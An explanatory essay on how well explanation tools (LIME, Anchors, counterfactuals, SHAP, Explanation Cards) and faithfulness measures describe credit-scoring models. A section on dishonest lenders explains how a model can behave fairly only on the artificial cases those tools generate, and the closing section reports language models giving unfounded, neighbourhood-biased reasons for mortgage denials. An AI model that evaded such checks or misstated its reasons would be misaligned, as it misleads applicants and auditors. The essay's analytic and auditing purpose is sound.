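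If the width is so large that all four cases in the table count equally, the best-fitting formula subtracts 0.08 for low income and 0.10 for high debt, the same as the Shapley values. If the width is so small that the reference applicant, who differs in both respects, hardly counts, the formula subtracts 0.11 and 0.13. It then fits the other three cases exactly but predicts 0.66 for the reference applicant, whom the model scores at 0.60.

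LIME does not determine how wide the neighbourhood should be. The ICO's *Annexe 3*, a guide to supplementary explanation methods, says that how to define the neighbourhood remains unclear and that small changes in its scale can produce very different explanations. Two runs on the same applicant can also differ because LIME generates its cases at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's own output.

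The officer can say, "For cases close to yours, as the tool defines close, a simple formula that weighs debt slightly more than income comes within this margin of the model's scores." The officer could easily misread this as "Every £1,000 you pay off will raise your score by the same amount." A linear formula always gives each £1,000 the same effect, whatever the model does. With the real model, the first £5,000 of repayment might change nothing, and the score might then jump.

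Ribeiro and colleagues accept that if the model is highly nonlinear even near the applicant, there may be no linear formula that describes it faithfully. They suggest estimating how well the formula fits and showing the user that estimate. If a lender leaves it off the screen, its officers see coefficients with no indication of whether they describe the model.

LIME is more convincing as a way to raise suspicions. In one example from the original paper, a classifier separated messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy on test data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A rough approximation of the model was enough here because an engineer could follow it up by searching the data for the word, which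 an applicant who receives LIME's coefficients in a letter cannot do.

### Anchors: a rule that almost settles the outcome

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), a later paper by the same researchers, describes a tool that uses a rule instead of numerical weights. The tool finds a rule that fits the case and that almost always leads the model to the same decision. For the loan applicant, the rule might be "income below £18,000 and debt above £12,000".

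The precision of such a rule is the share of cases satisfying it that get the same decision as the applicant. Its coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy it. The tool tries out conditions, generates cases that meet them and runs the model on each. *MAnchors* (2025) defines the output as the rule with the greatest coverage among those whose precision reaches a set threshold with high probability. The default threshold is 0.95, according to *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024).

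An anchor that names both low income and high debt can show the officer that the decision depends on their combination, which the SHAP attributions hide. An anchor that names only one would probably fall short of the threshold, because either one leads to approval when the other feature is at its reference value.

The officer can say, "Your income and debt fall in these ranges, and the model refuses at least 95% of the cases the tool generates within those ranges." This statement is easy to misread in several ways.

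Precision measures how consistently the model refuses cases that fit the rule, not how often such borrowers fail to repay. One mistake is therefore to read 95% precision as 95% accuracy about people. A model that consistently refuses good borrowers will produce rules with high precision. The cases are also not necessarily real people. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), which describes a forerunner of the method, defines precision as an average over whatever distribution the tool draws cases from. If the tool mixes features freely, some cases may combine them in ways no lender ever sees.

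The rule gives conditions that are nearly sufficient for refusal and does not cover cases outside them. An applicant is more likely to think that getting out of the range will get them the loan, but one who cuts a debt to £11,900 may be refused again. The model's behaviour may not change at £12,000. The Alan Turing Institute notes that the method has to divide continuous quantities such as income into bands, which can create arbitrary thresholds. It adds that the tool may find no suitable rule if the required precision is too strict or the model too complex.

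A rule can also be precise because it covers hardly anyone. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* found that the rules from Anchors had relatively high coverage for decision trees and random forests, but not for LightGBM, a more complex method that builds many trees in sequence. A rule with six conditions that fits only a handful of people does little more than restate the applicant's file. The officer should therefore see the coverage next to the precision.

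### Counterfactual explanations: a similar case with a different result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of someone who was refused a loan when their income was £30,000 and would have been offered one if it had been £45,000. Their definition keeps all other variables the same.

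To find such a statement, the tool searches for an altered version of the applicant's data that gets the desired result while staying as close as possible to the original. It needs a measure of closeness, and Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The sum runs over the features, and MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how much it typically varies from person to person. Dividing by it makes a £1,000 change in income count for little if incomes vary widely. Adding absolute rather than squared differences favours answers that change only a few features and so are easier to explain.

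Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance measure matters, using a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, college grades and entrance exam score. They searched for changes that would have given one student with a poor predicted grade an average one. With plain squared distances, the search raised the student's college grade average from 3.3 to 5.3, on a scale that normally stops at 4. With the weighted measure, it left the college grades alone and raised the exam score from 28 to 33.5. Both searches also changed the student's race from black to white. No student could act on that change, but it showed that the model's predictions depended on race.

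The loan case has at least two true counterfactuals, since correcting the debt gives 0.55 and correcting the income gives 0.53. If the tool outputs only the one about debt, the applicant will blame the debt, though with a slightly different distance measure they might have blamed their income. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals for this kind of reason. The ICO warns that when many features could change the result, any selection may seem arbitrary, and it advises using counterfactuals alongside other methods.

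The officer can say, "If our records had shown the reference level of debt and everything else had been the same, the model would have scored you 0.55 and we would have approved the loan." This is a statement about the model's inputs, but it is easily misread as a promise that the applicant will get the loan if they pay their debt down to that level. Wachter and colleagues treat the features as independent and do not model how one affects another. They defend this as sensible when people are checking their data for errors. If the debt figure is wrong, correcting it changes nothing else in the file, so the counterfactual describes exactly what will happen. But paying off a real debt takes time and money. By the time the applicant has finished, they will be older and may have less in savings, and the lender may have replaced the model.

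### How much an explanation rules out

In most of these mistakes, people draw conclusions about other cases from an explanation of one, such as conclusions about the next applicant or the same applicant in two years. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask when an explanation supports any such conclusion.

They start from what the recipient already knows about the model. Suppose the officer knows only that it is a decision tree of some kind. Many trees are possible, and the score of 0.42 rules out every tree that would have scored this applicant differently. The explanation may rule out more. Günther and colleagues call it informative if this narrows down what the model could do with other people. Formally, let F be the set of possible models, f the actual one and x₀ the applicant. Then

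F_predict = all g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F_explain = all g in F_predict for which the same explanation is correct at x₀

To test the explanation, we can draw a random sample of other applicants and list every pattern of scores that the models in each set could give them. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample, there is some chance that F_predict allows a pattern that F_explain rules out. Otherwise, the officer knows no more about how the model treats these people than the score alone showed.

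This is a low bar. An explanation passes if it restricts the model's behaviour even in a tiny region around the applicant. The common methods still fail when the recipient cannot assume that the model is simple:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Decision trees of unlimited depth | The depth has a known limit |
| Anchors | Decision trees of unlimited depth, if precision is below 100% | The depth has a known limit, or precision is exactly 100% |
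| Counterfactual | Deep trees and continuous functions, if it is just some case with the other result | The depth has a known limit, or no closer case gets the other result |
| Gradient (the model's slope at x₀) | Differentiable functions in general | The slope is limited and cannot change quickly |

The researchers classify LIME as a variant of the gradient method, though they prove the theorem for gradients themselves. The exception for the closest counterfactual has little practical value, because the usual search methods are not guaranteed to find it.

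The proofs show how much a complex model can vary and still produce the same explanation. SHAP attributions, for example, depend only on the model's average score and its scores for cases that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can isolate each of a thousand other people in a tiny region and give them any scores at all without changing the applicant's attributions. For the same reason, the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more of them doesn't help.

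The loan example can illustrate the problem on a small scale. A second model could give the same scores as the lender's for the reference applicant (0.60) and the real one (0.42), but give 0.49 for low income alone and 0.47 for high debt alone. Income's two effects would then be −0.11 and −0.05, and debt's would be −0.13 and −0.07, so the attributions would still be −0.08 and −0.10. Correcting either feature alone gets the applicant the loan under the lender's model, but leaves the score below 0.50 under the second. An officer who has only the score, the reference score and the SHAP values can't distinguish the two models, and so can't tell the applicant whether less debt would have been enough. The two middle rows of the table would answer that question, and the lender could get them by running the model two more times.

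The theorems concern only what an explanation rules out with certainty, so it is reasonable to object to reading too much into them. A model that gives a thousand people their own compartments is possible, but ordinary training on ordinary loan data is unlikely to produce one. An officer who has seen hundreds of SHAP outputs may have good reason to expect the next one to follow the pattern. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version of the theorems for future work and accept that the methods are useful for exploring data and finding bugs.

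The objection is weaker when the recipient is an applicant. Applicants see one explanation, have no experience of the model and cannot test it. Only the lender can find out whether the model behaves smoothly around their case. Günther and colleagues conclude that an explanation needs extra information about how simple or stable the model is, and that the recipient must also receive this information. Using a model simple enough to read would also provide it.

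### Explanation Cards

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) builds on that conclusion by proposing that whoever supplies an explanation should check the inferences readers are likely to draw from it and state in plain words which of them hold. The resulting document is called an Explanation Card.

Their main example is a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and suggests raising the balance to $14,000. She decides to save for two years. In making this plan, she relies on assumptions that the counterfactual itself does not support:

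- **Monotonicity.** If $14,000 is enough, then $16,000 is enough as well.
- **Stability of the counterfactual.** $14,000 will still be enough when she is 34 and her income has changed a little.

Günther and colleagues think the applicant may also assume stability around the input, meaning that applicants much like her would get the same refusal and the same advice. All of these assumptions can be false even when the counterfactual is true. The researchers trained a random forest on American survey data to predict high incomes. One counterfactual for a positive prediction involved working longer hours, but increasing the hours further made the prediction negative again.

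Each assumption has a precise test. The counterfactual is stable if it lies inside a box (a range for each feature) where the model approves every case. There is stability around the input if the applicant lies inside a box where the model refuses every case but would approve each one after the suggested change. Monotonicity in savings means that an approved case stays approved when any amount is added to its savings. The researchers prove that, for continuous models, a counterfactual is informative if and only if it has at least one of the two kinds of stability. Monotonicity alone is not enough because it concerns only a single line of cases, and a random sample of people will almost never include anyone on that line.

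With a decision tree, the provider can read these boxes directly from the model. Every path through the tree is a series of conditions such as "savings above 100", and the conditions on the path to an approval mark out the box. The researchers did this for a tree that they trained on the South German Credit dataset, a set of loan records with amounts in Deutschmarks. Their card tells an applicant who has no savings to open a savings account and put 100 DM in it. It adds that:

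- more than 100 DM will also do, provided the applicant does not open a checking account;
- housing and other credits make no difference;
- changes in other features, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, may alter the decision;
- applicants under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings get the same refusal and the same advice.

This is far more useful than the counterfactual alone. The applicant learns that a new job could upset the plan, and the officer can see how many other people the advice would fit. The card also shows that opening a checking account could put the loan at risk, a condition the lender might struggle to defend. Many applicants would want to know why, but the card only describes the model's behaviour without giving a reason for it.

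The example is also easy because the model is a single decision tree, which a lender could print out. The card therefore works best where the officer least needs a separate tool. The boxes are harder to read off a large forest or a neural network. The technician could rescore the applicant with lower debts, slightly different incomes and two more years of age, and report how often the applicant was still approved. That would be good evidence, but it would prove nothing about untried combinations.

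The researchers' card for SHAP, designed for a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease, applies to more complex models and is harder to read. The tool takes the 50 patients most similar to the one in question and plots the attribution for age against each patient's age. It then changes only the age of each patient and adds dotted lines to show the highest and lowest results. The plot is a fair guide to how age affects the prediction if the lines are close together, but not if they are far apart. In one example, the attributions rose with age across the group, but the score of the patient in question fell when the researchers raised only that patient's age. Changing the age had also changed the attributions of other features. The lines come from a few dozen patients, so they are weaker evidence about other similar patients.

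Someone has to design a separate card for each method and use, and Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether the cards reduce misreading. An applicant could easily misread the loan card, which says that the advice "remains valid as long as you do not open a checking account". This means only that the lender can't guarantee that the advice still holds for someone who opens one, but an applicant could take it as a warning that the lender will then refuse the loan.

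## Testing whether the tool describes the model truly

If a tool reports that debt lowered an applicant's score most when the postcode actually lowered it most, the loan officer will pass on a false reason in good faith. The officer has no cause to check it, because the screen would look the same if the tool were right, and high debt is a respectable reason to refuse a loan. Teaching officers to be more careful or candid won't prevent this mistake. Someone who can run the model, usually the lender's technician, has to compare the tool's output with what the model does.

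That comparison tests faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour in the case being explained. An explanation can be faithful even if the model is wrong about the applicant, and a faithful explanation of a bad model shows the model's bad reasons.

### Three measures and one refusal

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines the measures that researchers use to score faithfulness. For most of these measures, researchers change some of the inputs, run the model again and compare the results. They compare a score s, which is higher when the model supports the output more strongly. Here the output is a refusal, so s can be 1 minus the credit score, which gives 0.58 for the applicant and 0.40 for the reference applicant.

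Two of the measures apply to a list of named reasons, R:

Comprehensiveness(R) = s(x) − s(x without R)

Sufficiency(R) = s(x) − s(x with only R)

Comprehensiveness is the drop in support for the refusal when the technician takes the named facts away, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop when the technician takes everything else away. Despite the name, a low value is good, because it means that the named facts support the refusal almost as strongly on their own. DeYoung and colleagues devised both measures for text, where taking something away means deleting words. A loan model needs a value for every input, so the technician substitutes the reference applicant's value. The credit score was 0.53 with high debt alone and 0.55 with low income alone, which gives:

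| Reason named | s with only this fact | Sufficiency (low is good) | s without this fact | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Income | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

"Debt" is the better reason on both measures. With only two features, the measures must rank the reasons the same way, because removing debt is the same as keeping only income. Naming both features would give a perfect sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.18, so a fair comparison requires lists of the same length.

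The result changes if the technician tests the decision instead of the score. Removing either fact turns the refusal into an approval, and so does keeping only one of them. An officer who says "It was your debt" is therefore right if he means that the refusal depended on the debt, but wrong if he means that the debt alone was enough to cause it.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues devised, applies to numerical attributions. It measures how well they predict what happens when the inputs change:

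Infidelity(φ) = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φ is the list of attributions and I is a change to the inputs. If I resets certain facts to their reference values, φ·I is the sum of the attributions for those facts, and the term in square brackets is the actual drop in s. Lower infidelity is better. For this applicant, the Shapley values were 0.08 for income and 0.10 for debt, while LIME with a narrow neighbourhood gave 0.11 and 0.13. All four values are positive because s measures support for refusal.

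| Facts reset | Actual drop in s | Shapley prediction | Narrow LIME prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Debt | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Both | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

If the technician resets one fact at a time, LIME has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.0009. If the test also includes resetting both facts together and weights all three rows equally, the Shapley values do better, with 0.0006 against LIME's 0.0012. So the choice of test cases can reverse the result even when the measure stays the same.

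### How the measures come to disagree

With more than two features, the measures can contradict one another. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a four-input model. In the version below, the input names are invented, and s runs from 0 to 20. Each explanation lists the attributions for low income, high debt, missed payments and short credit history, in that order. The two inputs with the largest attributions are its reasons.

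| Attributions | Reasons named | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | Income, debt | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Debt, missed payments | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Missed payments, short history | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on one measure. Resetting income alone cuts s from 20 to 8, so the attribution of 12 is exactly right, as are the attributions for the other three facts. But income matters only in combination with other facts. With low income and high debt alone, s is just 1, so that pair scores badly on sufficiency. Removing missed payments and short history leaves only low income and high debt, so s again falls to 1, which gives the removed pair the best comprehensiveness. Adding an adverse fact never reduces the support for refusal, so the model is not perverse.

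A constructed example proves only that such conflicts are possible, but *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) found them in practice. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) tested reasons that language models write themselves and found that two measures disagreed in about 48% of cases on one dataset. The 2022 study proposed testing the measures themselves by their "diagnosticity", the probability that a measure gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. This helps rule out measures that score real explanations no better than random ones. It can't settle which row of the table is best, because that requires knowing beforehand which explanation is more faithful.

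Shanklin and colleagues trace the conflicts to three choices that every such measure contains:

- **Which comparisons to make.** The evaluator may reset facts singly, in random groups or in order of importance, and may use different reference values.
- **What counts as a favourable response.** It may be a fall in the score, a score that holds steady or a change of the predicted size.
- **How to combine the results.** Most measures take an average, but some use a correlation. Doubling every attribution leaves the correlation unchanged, though the predictions may now be badly wrong.

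They describe eight measures in these terms, which fall into three groups according to the claim they test:

| Claim about "debt" | Measures |
|---|---|
| Resetting debt changes the score by about the stated amount, or in proportion to it | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| The score depended on debt | Comprehensiveness, area over the perturbation curve, prediction gap on important features |
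| Debt was enough to support the score, or the other facts hardly mattered | Sufficiency, insertion, prediction gap on unimportant features |

Small differences between metrics in the same group can matter too. The prediction gap on important features counts changes in the prediction in either direction, so an explanation can score well by naming a fact that helped the applicant. That is fine for a developer looking for influential inputs, but it makes no sense in a letter explaining why the lender refused a loan.

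Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement that people have not fully specified. An explanation must make an accurate claim about the model, but a list of reasons or numbers does not determine what that claim is. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures define different quantities, rather than imperfectly measuring the same one, so better measurement would not make them agree. Their argument is strong because their three-part descriptions reproduce each measure's rankings exactly.

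They are less convincing when they deny that researchers hold rival ideas of faithfulness. Someone who thinks an explanation must match the model's internal computation holds a rival idea, but the framework excludes the tests they would want because it admits only tests that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs. This matters little for a loan refusal, where the applicant wants to know which facts made the difference. The lender can choose a test based on what the loan officer will tell the applicant. An officer who says "Your debt lowered your score" needs a test of whether the score depends on debt, while one who quotes a figure needs a test of whether the figure predicts anything.

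### How one bank proposed to choose its reasons

American lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select them, for which the bank later sought a patent. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, set out the procedure:

1. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
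2. Combine closely related inputs, such as several measures of late payment, into one factor.
3. Use Baseline Shapley to divide the gap in predicted risk between the applicant and the reference among the factors.
4. Give the factors with the largest shares as the reasons.

The grouping in the second step prevents tests on unrealistic applicants. If the technician resets an applicant's total debt but leaves the monthly repayments unchanged, the result may be unlike anyone in the training data, and the model's score means little. Grouping also changes the reasons given in the letter. In the bank's simulated data, one applicant's two largest single contributions were the number of accounts 30 days overdue and the total amount overdue, so a letter with two reasons would have listed late payment twice. After grouping, late payment counted once, and the second reason became a short credit history.

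Shanklin and colleagues show that the procedure contains a faithfulness test, though nobody presented it as one. Choosing the reasons with the largest Shapley shares is mathematically equivalent to resetting random groups of factors, with particular weights, and choosing the reasons whose presence in a reset group best correlates with a drop in support for the refusal. They then ask whether the purpose of a refusal letter justifies two of the choices in that test.

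#### The reference profile

They think the setting does justify a reference close to the standard for approval. The letter has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them. One of the official examples for American lenders compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The letter should also help applicants see where they fell short, and comparing them with an outstanding customer does that poorly.

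The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its illustration uses a much safer one. The model refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 0.25. The applicant's is 0.294, and the reference profile's, taken from the 75th percentile of every input, is 0.016. The procedure measures the gap between them in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). On this scale, the applicant is 3.24 above the reference but only 0.22 above the threshold, so about 93% of the gap lies in the range where the bank would have approved the loan. The procedure attributes 59% of the gap to a short credit history and 36% to recent credit enquiries. These figures may correctly explain how the applicant differs from an excellent customer, but they are a doubtful guide to why the loan was refused.

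Moving the reference close to the threshold still leaves many different people to choose from. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, tested the effect of this choice on simulated credit records. Sudjianto had also worked on the bank's procedure. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had only just passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant. Switching between these two ways of choosing changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true risks, which are known in a simulation, changed it for only about 7%.

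One applicant had a recent serious missed payment and was using 53% of their available credit. When the applicant was compared with the random group, the missed payment was the main reason. When they were compared with the people with similar payment histories who had passed, the main reason was credit use, because those people were using only 27% of their credit on average. Both comparisons are sensible and the Shapley method doesn't favour either, so a lender has to choose one and be able to defend it.

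#### Facts that matter only together

The other choice, which Shanklin and colleagues leave open, is how to treat combined effects. In their example, a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and credit enquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. The Shapley method splits the 4 evenly, giving each factor 2, so a letter giving the two largest contributions names missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would remove the whole 4. If that figure is wrong, the letter gives the applicant no reason to check it.

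Ranking each fact by what happens when the lender corrects it alone would solve this problem but create another. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two facts is adverse, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes none of the penalty to either fact. Splitting the effect between them is a fair way to share responsibility, but single corrections are better for finding consequential errors, and a refusal letter is supposed to do both. A lender could list the combination as one reason ("high credit use together with a short credit history"), which seems more honest than splitting the effect into separate entries.

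The case study covers refusals that follow automatically from the model and its threshold. If an officer can override the model, even an accurate list of the factors behind the model's output may leave out the officer's reasons.

### When two tools disagree about the same applicant

Running a second tool is an easy check, but its results often differ from the first tool's. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several tools on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. By disagreement, they meant that the tools' results differed on which features mattered most, how those features ranked, or whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. Differences in the raw numbers did not bother them, since the tools use different scales. One interviewee recalled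 a refused loan for which bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one tool and weighed against it according to another.

Krishna and colleagues compared six tools on several models and datasets. The tools' explanations differed more on the German Credit data, which has 20 features, than on criminal justice data with seven. They differed at least as much for neural networks as for logistic regression. The researchers also showed conflicting explanations to people who work with or study such tools. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite tool, or offered no way to decide.

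Later studies of credit data have found similar results. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features across a whole dataset, but LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025), several versions of SHAP agreed on the top ten features of the German Credit data, while LIME shared only six of them.

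Some differences between tools' explanations are noise. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's results for the same person varied between runs 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's did. The technician should run each tool several times before comparing it with another, because a difference no larger than a tool's own variation is not evidence that the tools disagree.

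Two tools can also disagree when both are right. For the loan applicant, LIME's 0.13 for debt is the exact effect of resetting the debt alone, while the Shapley value of 0.10 is the debt's share of the whole gap. Their average, 0.115, measures neither. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* objects to averaging two rankings for the same reason.

*XALIGN* (2026) recommends treating agreement between tools as a practical sign that an explanation is robust, and contradictions as a warning to investigate. Contradictions do warrant investigation, but agreement deserves less confidence. Several versions of SHAP may agree because they share a method, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between independent tools. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model so that the tools agree about it. This may produce a model that is easier to describe, but the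 agreement is then a result of the training and no longer independent evidence that the tools are right. For a single refusal, testing the disputed claim directly is usually better. If the tools disagree about whether bankruptcy counted against the applicant, the technician can change that entry and run the model again.

### A lender that prefers some reasons to others

So far the lender has been trying to find the truth. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) consider lenders that aren't in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. A developer looking for bugs wants the same thing as whoever supplies the explanation, but a refused applicant may want to use it to challenge the lender. The lender therefore has an incentive to supply an explanation that nobody can challenge.

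The lender does not need to lie, because it controls the tool, the tool's settings, the exact shape of the model and the reference data, all of which affect the result. Bordt and colleagues found that, on the German Credit data, a common type of opaque model allowed more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. When they generated counterfactuals for one model, fewer than half also worked for another model that had made the same decision about the same person. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found, in 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, that models with matching predictions can get different attributions, depending largely on the type of model. A lender with two equally accurate models could therefore pick the one whose reasons sound better.

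The reference data can hide discrimination. A model might take 0.10 off every woman's score and otherwise use only financial data. If the lender compares a refused woman with men, her sex gets an attribution of −0.10. If it compares her with all applicants, half of them men, the figure is −0.05. If it compares her only with other women, the figure is zero. Bordt and colleagues constructed a similar case with two population groups, in which changing the reference data moved almost the whole attribution from one feature to another. An ordinary faithfulness test that also used only women as reference data would pass the explanation, because it would never change the applicant's sex.

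A dishonest lender could also build the deception into the model. Tools such as LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial cases, many of which look unlike any real applicant. The lender can make the model behave differently on those cases without affecting real decisions. The model might penalise an ethnic minority in real applications but use only income and debt whenever a case looks artificial. The tool would then give income and debt as the reasons for the model's decisions, and a loan officer who sees only the tool's output would pass on this false explanation in good faith. Krishna and colleagues cite work by Slack and others showing that LIME and SHAP are vulnerable to such attacks. Many faithfulness measures also rely on artificial cases, so they are vulnerable to the same trick.

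Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations pose a dilemma. People need true explanations to contest a decision or do better next time. But a complex model has no single true reason for its output, so the lender can choose among many plausible ones, and an outsider cannot show that it chose wrongly. An outsider without access to the model therefore cannot trust the explanation, and one who can run the model should test it directly and ignore the explanation.

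The premise about true reasons is too strong to justify giving up on explanations. Even if no explanation is uniquely correct, many are plainly wrong, such as a letter that blames a debt the model ignored. The analysis by Shanklin and colleagues also shows that a letter's purpose can rule out some mathematically acceptable choices. Sudjianto and Burakov's 32% shows how much freedom remains after that.

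The interests of lenders and applicants sometimes align. A lender loses money when it turns away good customers, so it may want its officers to catch the model's mistakes. The incentive to mislead is strongest when the true reason for a decision is embarrassing or unlawful. Bordt and colleagues' experiments show that lenders can mislead applicants, but not that they commonly do. Applicants still cannot tell whether their own lender is misleading them.

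### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is for the lender to choose one method before it scores anyone and use it for every applicant. The method would include the tool and its settings, a rule for choosing the reference, a grouping of related facts and the number of reasons to give. Shanklin and colleagues recommend reporting such choices and justifying them. Choosing in advance stops the lender from picking a convenient reason in each case. But the lender could still try a dozen methods beforehand and adopt the one whose reasons include postcodes least often, so it should also record the alternatives it tried and how often they would have changed the leading reason.

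An outside audit can check more. Bordt and colleagues distinguish between an examiner who can only submit cases and receive decisions and explanations, and one who can also read the source code and training data. Even the first can check whether explanations are consistent with the model, and can compare approval rates between groups on data that the lender did not choose. An examiner with the code may also find deliberate tricks or unreasonable settings. Neither examiner can tell which of two reasonable settings is correct. To guard against a model that behaves well only on artificial cases, the examiner should include real applications and check that the model under test reproduces the decisions the lender actually made.

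Bordt and colleagues think that such access makes the lender's explanations redundant. That seems right for finding discrimination, where the pattern across many decisions matters more than any one letter. It is less convincing for an applicant who was told by letter that their debt was the reason for the decision and wants to know whether that is true. An examiner who can run the model can find out by changing the debt figure and running it again. Bordt and colleagues accept that such tests may resemble explanation methods, and insist only that the examiner should design them. On that view, the audit gives the lender a reason to write accurate letters, because an examiner might check them.

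The Explanation Cards that Günther and colleagues propose would make this easier, since a statement such as "any savings above this amount will also do" is specific enough for an examiner to refute. But the lender writes the card, so without an examiner the applicant still has to take it on trust.

The lender can also accept limits on the model it uses. Nair and colleagues argue that credit models should be monotonic where experts expect it. For example, more missed payments should never lower the predicted risk. In their simulated data, a neural network with this constraint predicted defaults on new cases slightly better than one without it. Bordt and colleagues would go further and use interpretable models wherever society is unwilling to give the lender any discretion. They expect such models to be harder to manipulate, although in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this against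 a dishonest provider.

A simple model avoids the problem of combined effects, but its explanations still depend on the choice of reference. An invented scorecard deducts 2 points for every £1,000 of debt and adds 3 for every £1,000 of income. The applicant owes £12,000 and earns £16,000. Compared with someone who owes £4,000 and earns £20,000, they lose 16 points on debt and 12 on income, so the main reason is debt. Compared with someone who owes £8,000 and earns £22,000, they lose 8 on debt and 18 on income, so the main reason is income. The lender could still choose whichever comparison suited it. But an applicant or debt adviser with a copy of the scorecard could redo the sum with a different reference, and would know exactly how many points each £1,000 of debt or income added or removed.

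## When a language model supplies the reasons

A loan officer with a scorecard, a SHAP chart or a counterfactual must still put the explanation into words for the applicant. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write that explanation in seconds. Organisations use language models for this in two different ways, and researchers are also trying to read the reasons directly from a language model's internal workings.

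| Arrangement | What the officer receives | What would make it usable as grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The language model recommends a decision and states its reasons | A recommendation and a paragraph of reasons | Tests showing that the stated facts, and no unstated ones, change the recommendation |
| The language model puts another system's results into prose | A score and a readable text based on attributions or rules | A match between the text and those results, which must themselves be accurate |
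| Specialists analyse the language model's internal computation | A specialist's report, if anything | A check that changing the applicant's file has the effect the report predicts |

A recommendation with its own reasons and a prose version of SHAP values can look the same on screen. The officer needs to know which one they are reading, because only the SHAP version comes with a separate record to check it against.

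### Reasons for the model's own recommendation

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small language models as mortgage underwriters on 8,373 applications that American lenders had denied. Each model received two versions of every application, with identical finances but different neighbourhoods. The original neighbourhood had a large minority population, and the substitute was a mostly White one in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. The models had to approve or deny each version and choose their reasons from nine standard codes.

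Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood versions more often, by up to 20.6 percentage points. The reasons they gave also changed. When a model adapted for finance denied both versions of an application from a majority-Black neighbourhood in Georgia, it cited credit history for 52.6% of the original versions and 45.9% of the White ones. The prompt contained no information about credit history, so all these citations were unfounded.

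An officer who compared the reason with the file would catch that mistake, but others are harder to catch. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, another model cited inadequate collateral for 39.7% of the original versions and 25.4% of the White ones, although the loan-to-value ratio was the same. The file contains a figure for collateral, so the reason would look plausible. An audit of decisions alone would have found almost nothing wrong with a third model, which denied both versions at nearly the same rate. But in the same New York comparison, that model gave the reason "Other" for 51.3% of the original versions and 7.7% of the White ones.

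These were small models working from files with little information and no credit scores, which may have made them rely more on the neighbourhood. Telling them to ignore it did not reliably prevent this. One model showed a difference in credit-history reasons only after the researchers added that instruction.

#### Reasons left out

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes unsound explanations, which cite a fact that did not affect the answer, from incomplete ones, which omit a fact that did. American credit notices must avoid both faults. According to the official commentary that Shanklin and colleagues quote, the stated reasons must "relate only to those factors actually scored", and no principal reason may be left out.

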